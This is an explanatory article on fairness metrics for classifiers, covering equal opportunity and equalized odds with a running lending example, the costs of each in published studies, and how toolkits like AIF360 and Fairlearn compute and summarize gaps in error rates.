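| Equalized odds | 5/6 | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.700 |

To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender refuses one in eight of the Group 0 applicants it would otherwise accept, chosen at random. This turns away 60 more people who would repay and 10 more who would default, for a net increase of 50 mistakes. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender instead reverses one in six of its decisions in Group 0 at random. Both constraints give the same true positive rates and the same decisions in Group 1. Equalized odds leads to 50 more mistakes than equal opportunity because the lender makes 50 more loans to people in Group 0 who would default,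 only to raise that group's false positive rate to 0.30.

Dropping a constraint cannot lower the best achievable accuracy, because every rule that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity. The gain depends on how much better the classifier predicts one group than the other. Under equal opportunity, the lender can keep using its better information about the defaulters in Group 0.

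Equal opportunity doesn't constrain false positive rates, and here the adjustment makes them less equal. They were 0.20 and 0.30 before the adjustment and are 0.175 and 0.30 after it, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.125. Someone who monitored only the true positive rates would see their gap close and miss this increase.

### One threshold per group, or two

Drawing lots among accepted applicants is wasteful if the lender has a score. The lender can instead lower the true positive rate in Group 0 by raising that group's threshold, and so refuse the least promising applicants first.

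For equal opportunity, one fixed threshold per group is enough. If each group's ROC curve is continuous, every group has a threshold that gives any chosen true positive rate, so the lender only has to choose the rate. Hardt and colleagues show that the lender's cost is a convex function of this rate (it has a single valley), so a simple search finds the minimum. At the same true positive rate, the group whose outcomes the score predicts less well has a higher false positive rate, because its ROC curve is lower and therefore lies further to the right.

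Equalized odds requires the groups to share a single point, which usually lies below at least one of their curves. The lender can reach a point below a group's curve by using two thresholds for that group, for example by accepting everyone above 680, refusing everyone below 640 and drawing lots for those in between. Since the shared point cannot lie above any group's curve, the best true positive rate available at each false positive rate is the one on the lowest curve. Each additional group adds another curve that could be the lowest.

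Later work has given explicit formulas for the thresholds. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) summarizes the result that, under equal opportunity or equal false positive rates alone, the most accurate classifier applies one threshold per group to the true probability that Y = 1. Without any constraint, that threshold is 1/2. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give the thresholds for equal opportunity. For the shares of applicants in the running example, they are

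Group 0: 1/(2 − k/0.30) and Group 1: 1/(2 + k/0.20)

Of all applicants, a fraction 0.30 are in Group 0 and would repay, and a fraction 0.20 are in Group 1 and would repay. The lender adjusts a single number, k, until the two groups' true positive rates match. If k were 0.06, the lender would accept people in Group 0 with at least a 56% chance of repaying, and people in Group 1 with at least a 43% chance. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that equalized odds requires a correction for each of its two equations.

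Hardt and colleagues prove that post-processing can do as well as training a fair classifier from the start if the score is the true probability of repayment given all the features and the group. In that case, no other method can beat the best predictor derived from the score, under either definition. If the score only approximates this probability, the additional loss is at most 2√2 times the distance between the two. Among people with the same group and label, this distance is the largest difference, at any threshold, between the shares that the two scores place above it.

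Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, checked this on real data. They trained 11,000 models on census and medical survey data, some with methods designed to reduce gaps in error rates. They then adjusted the thresholds of the most accurate model for each task by group. At every level of equalized odds violation, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as all the others. They tested only tabular data, where existing methods probably come close to the ideal score, and not images or text. Other researchers have constructed artificial cases in which post-processing falls short.

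### The credit-score study of 2016

Hardt and colleagues estimated what each definition would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 for four groups (Asian, white, Hispanic and Black). Their hypothetical lender breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting. They compared four policies with the most profitable one, which sets a separate threshold for each group without any fairness constraint.

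| Policy | What is equal across groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | The score threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Acceptance rate of non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Acceptance rates of non-defaulters and of defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Acceptance rate of all applicants | 69.8% |

The race-blind policy gives up almost no profit, but it accepts a much smaller share of Black non-defaulters than of white or Asian ones. Demographic parity reverses this disadvantage. Equal opportunity gives up 7.2% of the maximum profit, and equalized odds gives up 19.8%. The score is most accurate for white borrowers. Equalized odds prevents the lender from using that accuracy and makes lending more cautious overall, so non-defaulters in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan.

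The ranking follows from the shapes of the ROC curves, but the percentages depend on choices Hardt and colleagues made. They chose default on any account as the outcome, partly because its higher rate makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds easier to see. A lender that cared only about defaults on its own new loans would have had different costs. The profits are for a hypothetical lender, and the scores are now more than twenty years old.

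### Who pays for poor predictions?

Hardt and colleagues regard part of this cost as useful. A lender that only maximizes profit may decide that learning to predict a small group well isn't worth the effort. It then refuses the group's good applicants because it can't identify them, and they have no way to improve its model. Equal opportunity requires the lender to accept the same share of good applicants from every group, so it makes more bad loans in the group it predicts poorly. The lender bears the cost of those loans and can reduce it by collecting better data.

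The incentive is stronger under equalized odds, because the number of mistakes added by predicting a small group badly does not shrink with the group. Suppose that Group 1 has only 100 applicants, with the same base rate and error rates as before. Without a constraint, the lender would make 230 mistakes. Under equalized odds, it must still make less accurate decisions across all 1,000 people in Group 0, which adds 100 mistakes, as many as when the groups were the same size. Equal opportunity adds only 10, because the lender can now minimize mistakes by leaving Group 0's decisions unchanged and accepting one in three of the people in Group 1 whom the classifier refused, which raises that group's true positive rate to 0.80. If better data made the classifier as accurate for Group 1 as for Group 0, neither constraint would add any mistakes.

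This argument is about a lender's incentives. Hardt and colleagues give no example of a company that improved its predictions in response to such a constraint, and better data may not exist or may cost more than the mistakes do.

With two groups of 1,000 applicants each, the adjustments in the table above change no decisions in Group 1. The rates become equal only because 60 people in Group 0 who would have repaid lose their loans. Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that fair machine learning methods level down by default, and uses cancer screening as an example. If a screening program detects cancer more reliably in one group, lowering its reliability in that group to match the other would satisfy the equations but cause more deaths.

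Narla found a related pattern in records from the lending platform Lending Club, using a demographic parity constraint. The original model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. After the adjustment the ratio was close to 1, but only because the predicted default rate had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter. The actual default rate among the borrowers was 20%. Part of the rise came from a change in what the software maximized, and Narla did not separate this from the effect of the constraint.

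The definitions do not require levelling down. The lender in the running example levels down because doing so adds fewer mistakes. Lowering the true positive rate in Group 0 by one percentage point adds 5 mistakes on balance, while raising it in Group 1 by one point adds 10 (4 fewer good applicants refused, but 14 more bad loans). A lender that placed more value on loans to people who would repay could level up instead. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with minimum rates that every group must reach. With a minimum true positive rate of 0.80, our lender would change nothing in Group 0 and accept one in three of those it had refused in Group 1. That gives loans to 40 more people who would repay and 140 more who would default. Accuracy falls to 0.70, the same as under equalized odds, and the false positive rates move apart, to 0.20 in Group 0 and 0.53 in Group 1. Levelling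 up with a weak classifier means many bad loans, which can harm the borrowers as well as the lender.

Hardt and colleagues answer that post-processing should be a last resort, used only when better features and more data are no longer an option. That is sound advice for a lender deciding how to spend its money, but it does little for the 60 applicants refused in the meantime. They bear part of the burden that, under the incentive argument, falls on the lender.

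Allowing a small gap is a more immediate remedy. In Cruz and Hardt's example, exact equalized odds needed randomized decisions, while a tolerance of 0.05 in each rate allowed every group to return to its own best curve. Our lender would still have to randomize because it has only a yes-or-no prediction, but with the same tolerance it would reverse one in twelve of its decisions in Group 0 instead of one in six. Its accuracy would be 0.725, so it would lose half as much accuracy as it does under exact equalized odds.

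### Newer estimates of the cost

Recent studies mostly allow such a tolerance, and find small losses of accuracy. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, compared several post-processing methods on the COMPAS records and on ACSIncome, a large data set for predicting income from American census surveys. They repeated each experiment 50 times with different random seeds. For equalized odds with a tolerance of 0.05, they used an existing method by Xian and Zhao:

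| Data | Model | Accuracy | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 2 groups | Unconstrained | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| COMPAS, 2 groups | Equalized odds | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| ACSIncome, 5 groups | Unconstrained | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| ACSIncome, 5 groups | Equalized odds | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In both cases, most of the gap in true positive rates disappeared, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. With equal opportunity alone and a tolerance of 0.10, the gap on ACSIncome fell from 0.25 to 0.11 with no measurable loss of accuracy. The false positive gap also fell, from 0.09 to 0.06, so equal opportunity does not always widen that gap as it does in the running example. Because the tolerances differ, these results do not show how much more accuracy is lost under equalized odds than under equal opportunity on the same data. They also do not contradict the much larger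 losses in the credit-score study, which measured profit under exact equality for a lender that loses 4.6 times as much on a bad loan as on a missed good one.

Accuracy falls further when developers add more conditions. Jiang and Dobriban also required acceptance rates, and the share of correct predictions among the people accepted, to be approximately equal across groups, again with a tolerance of 0.05. Accuracy dropped to 0.61 on COMPAS and 0.69 on ACSIncome. Even a rule chosen with knowledge of the test data reached only 0.62 and 0.69, so better post-processing could have avoided little of the loss.

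Sharma and colleagues estimate the lowest error that any classifier could achieve under equal opportunity or demographic parity, and use it as a benchmark for existing methods. They did not study equalized odds. They conclude that the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the data, the constraint and the tolerance, which is a reason not to quote a single figure for it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) examines demographic parity in predictions of reoffending, where accuracy appears to fall most for Black and Hispanic defendants, and argues that such comparisons exaggerate the loss.

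All these estimates assume that the adjustment works on new people, but sometimes it doesn't. Narla applied the threshold adjustment in Fairlearn, a widely used open-source toolkit, to 21 combinations of model and data set. Under the equalized odds constraint, the gap in error rates on test data narrowed in 15 of them and widened in 6. It almost vanished for one model of law students' bar exam results (0.53 to 0.01), but more than doubled for one model of agricultural loans (0.07 to 0.18), where it had been small before the adjustment. Three of the six failures involved random forests, a type of model that can fit its training records almost perfectly, and Narla had chosen the thresholds on those same records. In two cases where random forests had failed under demographic parity, choosing the thresholds on separate records turned the failure into an improvement.

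## How is the gap measured for yes-or-no predictions?

Equalized odds has two equations, and a classifier can violate each by a different amount. To summarize a model's violation in a single number, as Narla did, a tester has to combine the gap in true positive rates with the gap in false positive rates. Software toolkits combine them in several ways, which can give conflicting results about whether an adjustment made a classifier fairer.

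### Two gaps and three summaries

Let ΔTPR be Group 1's true positive rate minus Group 0's, and ΔFPR the same difference in false positive rates. For the lender in the running example, ΔTPR is 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10 and ΔFPR is 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10. The standard measures are all calculated from these two numbers. In the table, "abs" means absolute value.

| Measure | Formula | Range | Lender |
|---|---|---|---|
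| Equal opportunity difference | ΔTPR | −1 to 1 | −0.10 |
| False positive rate difference | ΔFPR | −1 to 1 | +0.10 |
| Equalized odds difference | the larger of abs(ΔTPR) and abs(ΔFPR) | 0 to 1 | 0.10 |
| Average absolute odds difference | ½ × (abs(ΔTPR) + abs(ΔFPR)) | 0 to 1 | 0.10 |
| Average odds difference | ½ × (ΔTPR + ΔFPR) | −1 to 1 | 0 |

AIF360, an open-source toolkit that IBM launched, computes all five. Users must name a privileged and an unprivileged group, and it subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's. With Group 0 as the privileged group, it gives the values in the table. *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) subtracts the rate for A = 1 from the rate for A = 0, which would make the lender's equal opportunity difference +0.10. A signed value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the order of subtraction. Fairlearn subtracts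 the smallest true positive rate from the largest, so its value is 0.10 whichever group is worse off and doesn't identify the disadvantaged group.

"Equalized odds difference" can also refer to two formulas. In Fairlearn it is the larger of the two gaps by default, but users can choose their mean, which for two groups is the average absolute odds difference. Cruz and Hardt used the larger gap. Both versions are zero only if both equations hold, and the larger gap is never more than twice the mean. If the larger gap is 0.05, neither rate differs by more than 0.05 between the groups, whereas a mean of 0.05 allows a gap of 0.10 in one rate if the groups are equal on the other.

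### Opposite gaps cancel

The lender fails both equations of equalized odds, but its average odds difference is zero because the two gaps cancel, as they did in Darlington's correlations. Yet according to AIF360's documentation, "A value of 0 indicates equality of odds."

As Yu and colleagues note, an average odds difference of zero means only that the sum of the true and false positive rates is the same in both groups. For the lender, 0.80 + 0.20 and 0.70 + 0.30 both equal 1. Half of that sum is the share of a group that the lender would accept if exactly half of the group would repay. The average odds difference is therefore the gap in acceptance rates that would remain if both groups had a base rate of 50%. This is reasonable to measure, and Yu and colleagues describe it as whether the predictor favours one group over the other, but it is closer to demographic parity than to equalized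 odds.

The gaps are likely to cancel when a classifier predicts one group less well than another, because it then tends to accept fewer of that group's repayers and more of its defaulters. If a lender predicted perfectly for Group 0 and tossed a coin for every applicant in Group 1, ΔTPR would be −0.50 and ΔFPR +0.50, so the average odds difference would be zero. Hardt and colleagues wanted equalized odds to penalize models that, like this one, perform well for only one group. The gaps don't cancel if the classifier accepts more of both repayers and defaulters from one group, because both gaps then have the same sign.

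The average odds difference leaves out the gap in balanced accuracy (the average of a group's true positive and true negative rates). The lender's balanced accuracy is 0.80 for Group 0 and 0.70 for Group 1. For any two numbers x and y, abs(x) + abs(y) equals the larger of abs(x + y) and abs(x − y), so the average absolute odds difference equals the size of the average odds difference or the size of the gap in balanced accuracy, whichever is larger. Someone who looks only at the average odds difference will miss any violation that consists of worse predictions for one group.

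Developers have criticized the measure for this reason. Ian Eisenberg proposed adding an average of the two gaps to Fairlearn, partly because AIF360 had one, and the maintainers debated it in Fairlearn's *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*. Miro Dudík pointed out that AIF360 lets the signs cancel, while the proposed function averaged absolute values. Another participant was very surprised by AIF360's choice, since the reason for looking at the two rates separately is to avoid the cancelling that happens in overall accuracy. One participant had reservations even about averaging absolute values, because good results on one rate could offset bad results on the other, and advised reporting the two rates separately. Fairlearn settled on using the larger gap by default and offering the mean as an option.

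In April 2024 André Cruz, Hardt's co-author, opened a complaint in AIF360's *Issues* titled "average_odds_difference metric is wrongly represented as an equalized odds relaxation". The Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference* also describes zero as perfect fairness under equalized odds, but lists as a limitation that the two gaps can offset each other. IBM's *Average odds difference metric*, a product documentation page updated in July 2025, describes the measure as a difference in false positive and false negative rates. Averaging those two signed gaps would give 0.10 for the lender instead of zero, but the gaps would cancel if the lender were instead more lenient towards everyone in one group.

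The signed average is still useful next to the equal opportunity difference. Yu and colleagues report both, and point out that equalized odds holds if both are zero. A reader who has the two signed values can also recover the missing gap, because

ΔFPR = 2 × (average odds difference) − ΔTPR

For the lender, this gives 2 × 0 + 0.10 = 0.10. The calculation doesn't work if a paper reports only absolute values, because the signs are lost.

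Yu and colleagues also propose a method that weights the training records so that favourable and unfavourable outcomes carry equal weight within every group. They prove that this makes the average odds difference zero on the training data when it is computed from the model's predicted probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions. They call this a partial condition for equalized odds because the two separate gaps can still differ from zero.

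### Did the correction help?

The three summaries lead to the same conclusion about whether equality is perfect, except when gaps cancel, but they can rank imperfect classifiers differently. The earlier adjustment for equal opportunity lowered Group 0's true positive rate to 0.70 and its false positive rate to 0.175, and left Group 1's rates at 0.70 and 0.30. The adjustment for equalized odds gave both groups rates of 0.70 and 0.30.

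| Measure | Original | Adjusted for equal opportunity | Adjusted for equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity difference | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| False positive rate difference | +0.10 | +0.125 | 0 |
| Equalized odds difference (larger gap) | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Average absolute odds difference | 0.10 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Average odds difference | 0 | +0.0625 | 0 |

The adjustment for equal opportunity increased the larger of the two gaps but reduced the mean absolute gap, because closing the gap in true positive rates outweighed the small increase in the gap in false positive rates. The average odds difference rose from zero to 0.0625, so someone using only that measure would wrongly conclude that the adjustment introduced bias where there was none.

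A developer who relied on the average odds difference would rate the original classifier as highly as the one that satisfies equalized odds exactly. Since the original is also more accurate (0.75 against 0.70), the developer would choose it and leave both gaps in place.

Choosing between the larger gap and the mean absolute gap is harder. The mean treats a percentage point of either rate as equally important, which few lenders or borrowers would accept. The larger gap avoids trading one rate for the other, but it doesn't change when only the smaller gap improves. If the lender closed its true positive gap and kept its false positive gap at 0.10, the larger gap would stay at 0.10. Publishing both gaps next to any summary avoids these problems.

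### Differences or ratios?

All the measures so far subtract one rate from another. Testers can divide instead. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, compared the two approaches. They define what we can call the ratio gap as 1 minus the smaller rate divided by the larger, so that zero again means equality:

ratio gap = 1 − smaller ÷ larger = (larger − smaller) ÷ larger

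The ratio gap is therefore the ordinary difference divided by the larger rate. Because no rate exceeds 1, the ratio gap is at least as large as the difference. If the ratio gap is 0.10, the difference is at most 0.10, but a small difference can come with a large ratio gap. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a tool wrongly predicts reoffending for 2% of the Black defendants who would not reoffend and 1% of the white defendants who would not. The difference is only 0.01, but the ratio gap is 0.5 because the tool makes this mistake twice as often for Black defendants.

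The two measures conflict most when rates are close to zero. Suppose two rates differ by 0.05. If both lie between 0.85 and 0.94, the ratio gap is between 0.053 and 0.056, so it hardly matters which measure we use. If they can lie anywhere between 0.01 and 0.41, the ratio gap can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.83.

To see which values occur in practice, Yeh and colleagues generated 1.5 million logistic regression models with random parameters in each of several settings. They used the COMPAS records and a collection of political statements labelled as true or false, for which the protected attribute was the speaker's party. When they removed the protected attribute and its proxies from the features, the differences in false positive and false negative rates stayed within a narrow range, but the ratio gaps still ranged from 0 to 1. A model may therefore meet a limit on the difference easily, even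 if nobody has tried to make it fair. However, most of these random models would be useless as classifiers.

Yeh and colleagues also trained models to limit each version of the gap, the difference and the ratio. The choice made little difference when they added the gap as a penalty during training. It mattered more with a method designed to guarantee with high confidence that a model stays within a limit. On the COMPAS records, limiting the difference in false negative rates produced models with widely varying ratio gaps, while limiting the ratio gap kept both measures under control. They recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference, and advise people who train with differences to report both. Custom seems to explain much of the current preference for differences. When they asked five teams that had published fairness papers about their choice of measure,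 all five had chosen the difference because earlier papers did.

The argument for ratios is strong when mistakes are rare, but the result depends on whether the tester counts successes or mistakes.

| Rate | Group 0 | Group 1 | Difference (absolute) | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| False negative rate | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.333 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.333 |
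| True negative rate | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.125 |

Under the lender's decisions, a repayer in Group 1 is 12.5% less likely to get a loan than one in Group 0 and 50% more likely to be refused. Fairlearn computes its equal opportunity ratio from true positive rates, which give 0.875 for the lender. Yeh and colleagues measure equal opportunity with false negative rates, which give a ratio of 0.667. The difference between the groups is 0.10 with either rate.

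Ratios also depend on which outcome is coded as 1, but the larger of the two absolute gaps does not. Fairlearn's equalized odds ratio is the smaller of the true positive ratio and the false positive ratio. For the classifier adjusted for equal opportunity, it is 0.583 when 1 means repayment (0.175 ÷ 0.30) and 0.848 when 1 means default (0.70 ÷ 0.825).

A difference in rates also converts directly into a number of people. Among 10,000 Black defendants who would not reoffend, a difference of 0.01 means 100 more people wrongly predicted to reoffend than at the white rate. If the two rates were 0.0002 and 0.0001 instead, the ratio gap would still be 0.5, but the difference would amount to one person. If one group's rate is zero, the ratio gap is 1, its maximum, however small the other group's rate.

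A developer can even reduce the ratio gap by letting the model make more mistakes. If the false positive rates in the example rose from 0.02 and 0.01 to 0.32 and 0.31, both groups would be worse off, but the difference would stay at 0.01 and the ratio gap would fall from 0.5 to about 0.03. This objection doesn't apply if the developer also limits the error rates.

Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that differences may be the practical choice, either because a law requires them or because they give a constraint that is easier to optimize. For rates between about 0.2 and 0.8, like the lender's, differences are easier to interpret than ratios, and their size is the same whether the tester counts errors or correct predictions. For rare mistakes, a difference can look negligible even when one group suffers them several times as often as the other, so a report should also give the ratio of the error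 rates.

### More than two groups

With three or more groups, a tester also has to decide what to compare each group with. Fairlearn's default method, "between_groups", subtracts the lowest group's rate from the highest. Its alternative, "to_overall", takes the largest difference between any group's rate and the rate for everyone.

The lender accepts 76% of all repayers, so Group 0's rate is 0.04 above the overall rate and Group 1's is 0.06 below it. The largest gap to the overall rate is 0.06, while the gap between the groups is 0.10. Because the overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest group rates, the largest gap to it is at least half the gap between those two rates and at most equal to it.

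The gap to the overall rate depends on the groups' sizes. If each group had 500 repayers, the overall rate would be 0.75 and the gap to it 0.05. If Group 0 had 900 and Group 1 had 100, the overall rate would be 0.79 and the gap 0.09. The measured violation would nearly double, even though the lender treated repayers in each group as before. The gap between the groups would remain 0.10.

The two methods are easy to mix up when training a model. Fairlearn's *Reductions* explains that the toolkit's training constraints limit how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate, so a limit of 0.01 allows a gap of up to 0.02 between groups. In one of its small examples, the true positive rates are 0.75 and 0.33 and the overall rate is 0.57. The groups differ from the overall rate by 0.18 and 0.24, and from each other by 0.42. A developer who trains with a limit of 0.05 and then tests with the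 default method can find a gap of 0.10 even if training worked perfectly and the test data match the training data.

The gap between the highest and lowest rates doesn't depend on the rates of the groups in between. Suppose four groups have true positive rates of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.70. The largest gap is 0.10, and it stays at 0.10 if the third group's rate also drops to 0.70. Measures that use every group's rate would change. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) lists several, including the variance and the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the groups' rates from their mean. Here the mean absolute deviation rises from 0.0375 to 0.05. That mean weights every group equally, unlike Fairlearn's overall rate, which weights every person equally.

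A few people can determine the largest gap. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* includes an example with 18 people in three groups, where the equalized odds difference is 1.0, the highest possible value. The groups' true positive rates are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40, a spread of only 0.20, so the result comes entirely from the false positive rates. One group has only two people with an unfavourable outcome, and the classifier accepted both, giving a rate of 1. Another has only one such person, whom the classifier refused, giving a rate of 0. Lum and colleagues show that the usual summaries overstate the true differences on average, most of all when groups are small, which makes confidence intervals important.

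Merging groups can avoid tiny samples but can also hide real gaps, as in the earlier example of race and sex. Many of AIF360's measures compare one privileged group with one unprivileged group, so a user with several groups has to merge some of them or run several comparisons.

With more than two groups, a tester who compares the highest rate with the lowest can still convert between differences and ratios. The largest difference divided by the highest rate equals one minus the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest. Other summaries, such as the variance, have no such simple conversion.

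### Where do tolerances come from?

A measured gap is almost never exactly zero, so testers often decide in advance how large a gap they will accept. A common limit is 0.1. Holistic AI's *Binary Classification*, the documentation for another open-source toolkit, gives −0.1 to 0.1 as the "fair area" for both the equal opportunity difference and the average odds difference. It gives no source or reasoning for this range, and no range for the false positive rate difference.

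A lender can pass both of those tests and still have a false positive gap larger than 0.1. For example, if its true positive rates for two groups are 0.80 and 0.70 and its false positive rates are 0.20 and 0.50, its equal opportunity difference is −0.10 and its average odds difference is +0.10. Both values are just inside their ranges, but the false positive rates are 30 percentage points apart.

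A tolerance of 0.1 is also useless for rare mistakes. If every group's false positive rate is below 0.1, no two groups can differ by 0.1, so the classifier passes. A tool that wrongly flagged 1% of one group and 9% of another would pass.

Researchers have used many other values. Jiang and Dobriban allowed gaps of 0.05 and 0.10, Yeh and colleagues tried six limits from 0.025 to 0.2, and Fairlearn's code examples use 0.01. They chose these values to compare methods or demonstrate software, so the values don't show how large a gap is acceptable in lending or medicine.

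The other familiar figure, 80%, comes from US employment law. Under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate for one group below 80% of another group's can serve as initial evidence of illegal discrimination. According to Fairlearn's guide, failing the test doesn't prove discrimination, since a court would still examine the circumstances and whether there was a causal link, and passing it doesn't rule out legal trouble. The guide considers the rule often misapplied and invalid outside its original setting.

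The rule applies to selection rates, so it sets no limit for error rates. Extending it to error rates would also give ambiguous results, because the lender could pass or fail on the same repayers depending on which rate is compared. Its true positive rate for Group 1 is 87.5% of the rate for Group 0, which would pass, but its false negative rate for Group 0 is 67% of the rate for Group 1, which would fail.

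Software implementations differ even for selection rates. Hardt and colleagues describe a one-sided version that tests only whether one particular group's acceptance rate is too low relative to the other's. Holistic AI accepts ratios from 0.8 to 1.2. The lender's acceptance rates are 0.46 and 0.56, so the lender passes if the tester divides the lower rate by the higher (0.82) and fails if the tester divides the higher by the lower (1.22). An upper limit of 1.25 would remove the inconsistency, because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

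None of these figures provides a legal standard for gaps in true or false positive rates. A lender that needs one has to look to the rules for its industry and country. Otherwise, it can choose a tolerance by looking at the consequences of the gaps. For Group 1, the lender's two gaps of 0.10 mean 40 fewer loans to repayers and 60 more to defaulters. Stating the tolerance in numbers of loans makes it easier to debate and shows that the two gaps may need different limits.

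### What to publish

The most useful thing a tester can publish is the confusion table for each group, with definitions of Y = 1 and Ŷ = 1, because readers can then compute whichever measure they prefer. If privacy rules prevent this, the true and false positive rates for each group, with the number of people each rate is based on, contain most of the same information.

Evaluators who report a summary measure should give its formula as well as its name. The formula should show the order of subtraction, how the measure combines the two gaps, and whether it compares groups with each other or with the overall rate. If evaluators report a ratio, they should specify which rates it uses. If they apply a tolerance, they should set it before seeing the results and explain their choice. They should also report a confidence interval for each gap. Systems that produce scores or choose among several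 classes need other measures, such as conditional mutual information.

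## How is the gap measured for scores, several classes and continuous outcomes?

The gaps in true and false positive rates describe a classifier at one threshold. If a lender later moves its cutoff, or uses the score to set interest rates, equality at the old cutoff guarantees nothing. Suppose that, among people who would repay, scores vary more in Group 0 than in Group 1:

| Threshold | Group 0 TPR | Group 1 TPR | ΔTPR |
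|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.85 | 0.95 | +0.10 |
| 640 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 680 | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.20 |

A cutoff of 600 favours Group 1, and a cutoff of 680 favours Group 0. A tester who checks only a cutoff of 640 finds no gap and misses both differences.

One score often serves several purposes. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) points out that the relative harm of false positives and false negatives, and so the best threshold, may depend on whether a risk score guides punishment or help. The company that develops a score may also not be the one that applies it, as with COMPAS. In risk-based pricing, there may be no threshold.

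### The largest gap and the average gap

One solution is to search every threshold for the largest gap. For each true label y, let

D(y) = the largest value, over all thresholds t, of abs(P(R > t | A = 0, Y = y) − P(R > t | A = 1, Y = y))

D(1) is the largest gap in true positive rates at any threshold, and D(0) is the largest gap in false positive rates. If we plot the share of each group's members with true label y who score above t, D(y) is the largest vertical distance between the two curves. Statisticians call this a conditional Kolmogorov distance. In the example, D(1) is at least 0.20. The score satisfies equalized odds exactly when D(0) and D(1) are both zero. Hardt and colleagues also defined a conditional Kolmogorov distance, but they used it to compare two different scores within the same group.

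The largest gap may occur at a threshold that nobody uses, and it doesn't show whether the gap is also wide at other thresholds. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, instead average the absolute gap over all thresholds. If the three thresholds in the table were the only ones and counted equally, the average would be 0.10. They also report the gap in each direction separately, here 0.03 in favour of Group 1 and 0.07 in favour of Group 0. Comparing the groups' mean scores would lose this information, because gaps in opposite directions cancel.

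Becker and colleagues, who work for the credit bureau SCHUFA, prove that when all thresholds are weighted equally, the average gap equals the Wasserstein distance divided by the length of the scale. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution. In the earlier example, where Group 1's scores ran 20 points lower among people with the same true label, that distance is 20 points. On a scale from 300 to 850, the average gap is therefore 20/550, or 0.036, even though the gap in true positive rates at a cutoff of 640 was 0.20. The average is low because few people score near most of the possible thresholds.

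A company could exploit this by stretching the parts of the scale where gaps are small and compressing the rest, which would lower the average without changing anyone's rank. Becker and colleagues therefore propose a second version that weights each threshold by how many people score there. This version depends only on how the score ranks people, so rescaling doesn't change it.

### The area between ROC curves

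Researchers also compare the groups' ROC curves. The simplest comparison subtracts one AUC from the other, but if the curves cross, the differences cancel. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) describes an alternative that avoids this, the absolute between-ROC area:

ABROCA = ∫ abs(ROC₀(p) − ROC₁(p)) dp, for p from 0 to 1

Here ROC₀(p) is Group 0's true positive rate at the threshold that gives Group 0 a false positive rate of p, and ROC₁(p) is the same for Group 1. The groups may need different thresholds to reach the same p, so ABROCA does not measure what happens when a lender applies one cutoff to everyone. With the 20-point shift, the two curves coincide and ABROCA is zero. A positive value shows that the score violates equalized odds, but a zero doesn't rule out a violation. Becker and colleagues criticize measures based on ROC curves for missing significant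 biases.

ABROCA is still useful for checking whether a score ranks people equally well within each group. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024) used it to compare prediction models with Denmark's existing college admissions system, which produces rankings but no scores. Becker and colleagues' population-weighted average also needs only a ranking, and unlike ABROCA, it would detect the 20-point shift.

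### Three or more classes

For the lender that sorts borrowers into those who will pay on time, pay late or default, equalized odds requires equal rates in both groups for every pair of true and predicted class. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) expresses such criteria through one confusion table per group, with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Dividing each row by its total gives the rates to compare:

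| True class | Group | Predicted on time | Predicted late | Predicted default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| On time | 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Late | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Late | 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Default | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Default | 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Equalized odds amounts to six separate equations here, but training methods often use more constraints. In *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026) require each group's rate to be neither above nor below the overall rate for every pair of true and predicted classes. With K classes and two groups, that makes 4K² inequalities, or 36 for this lender.

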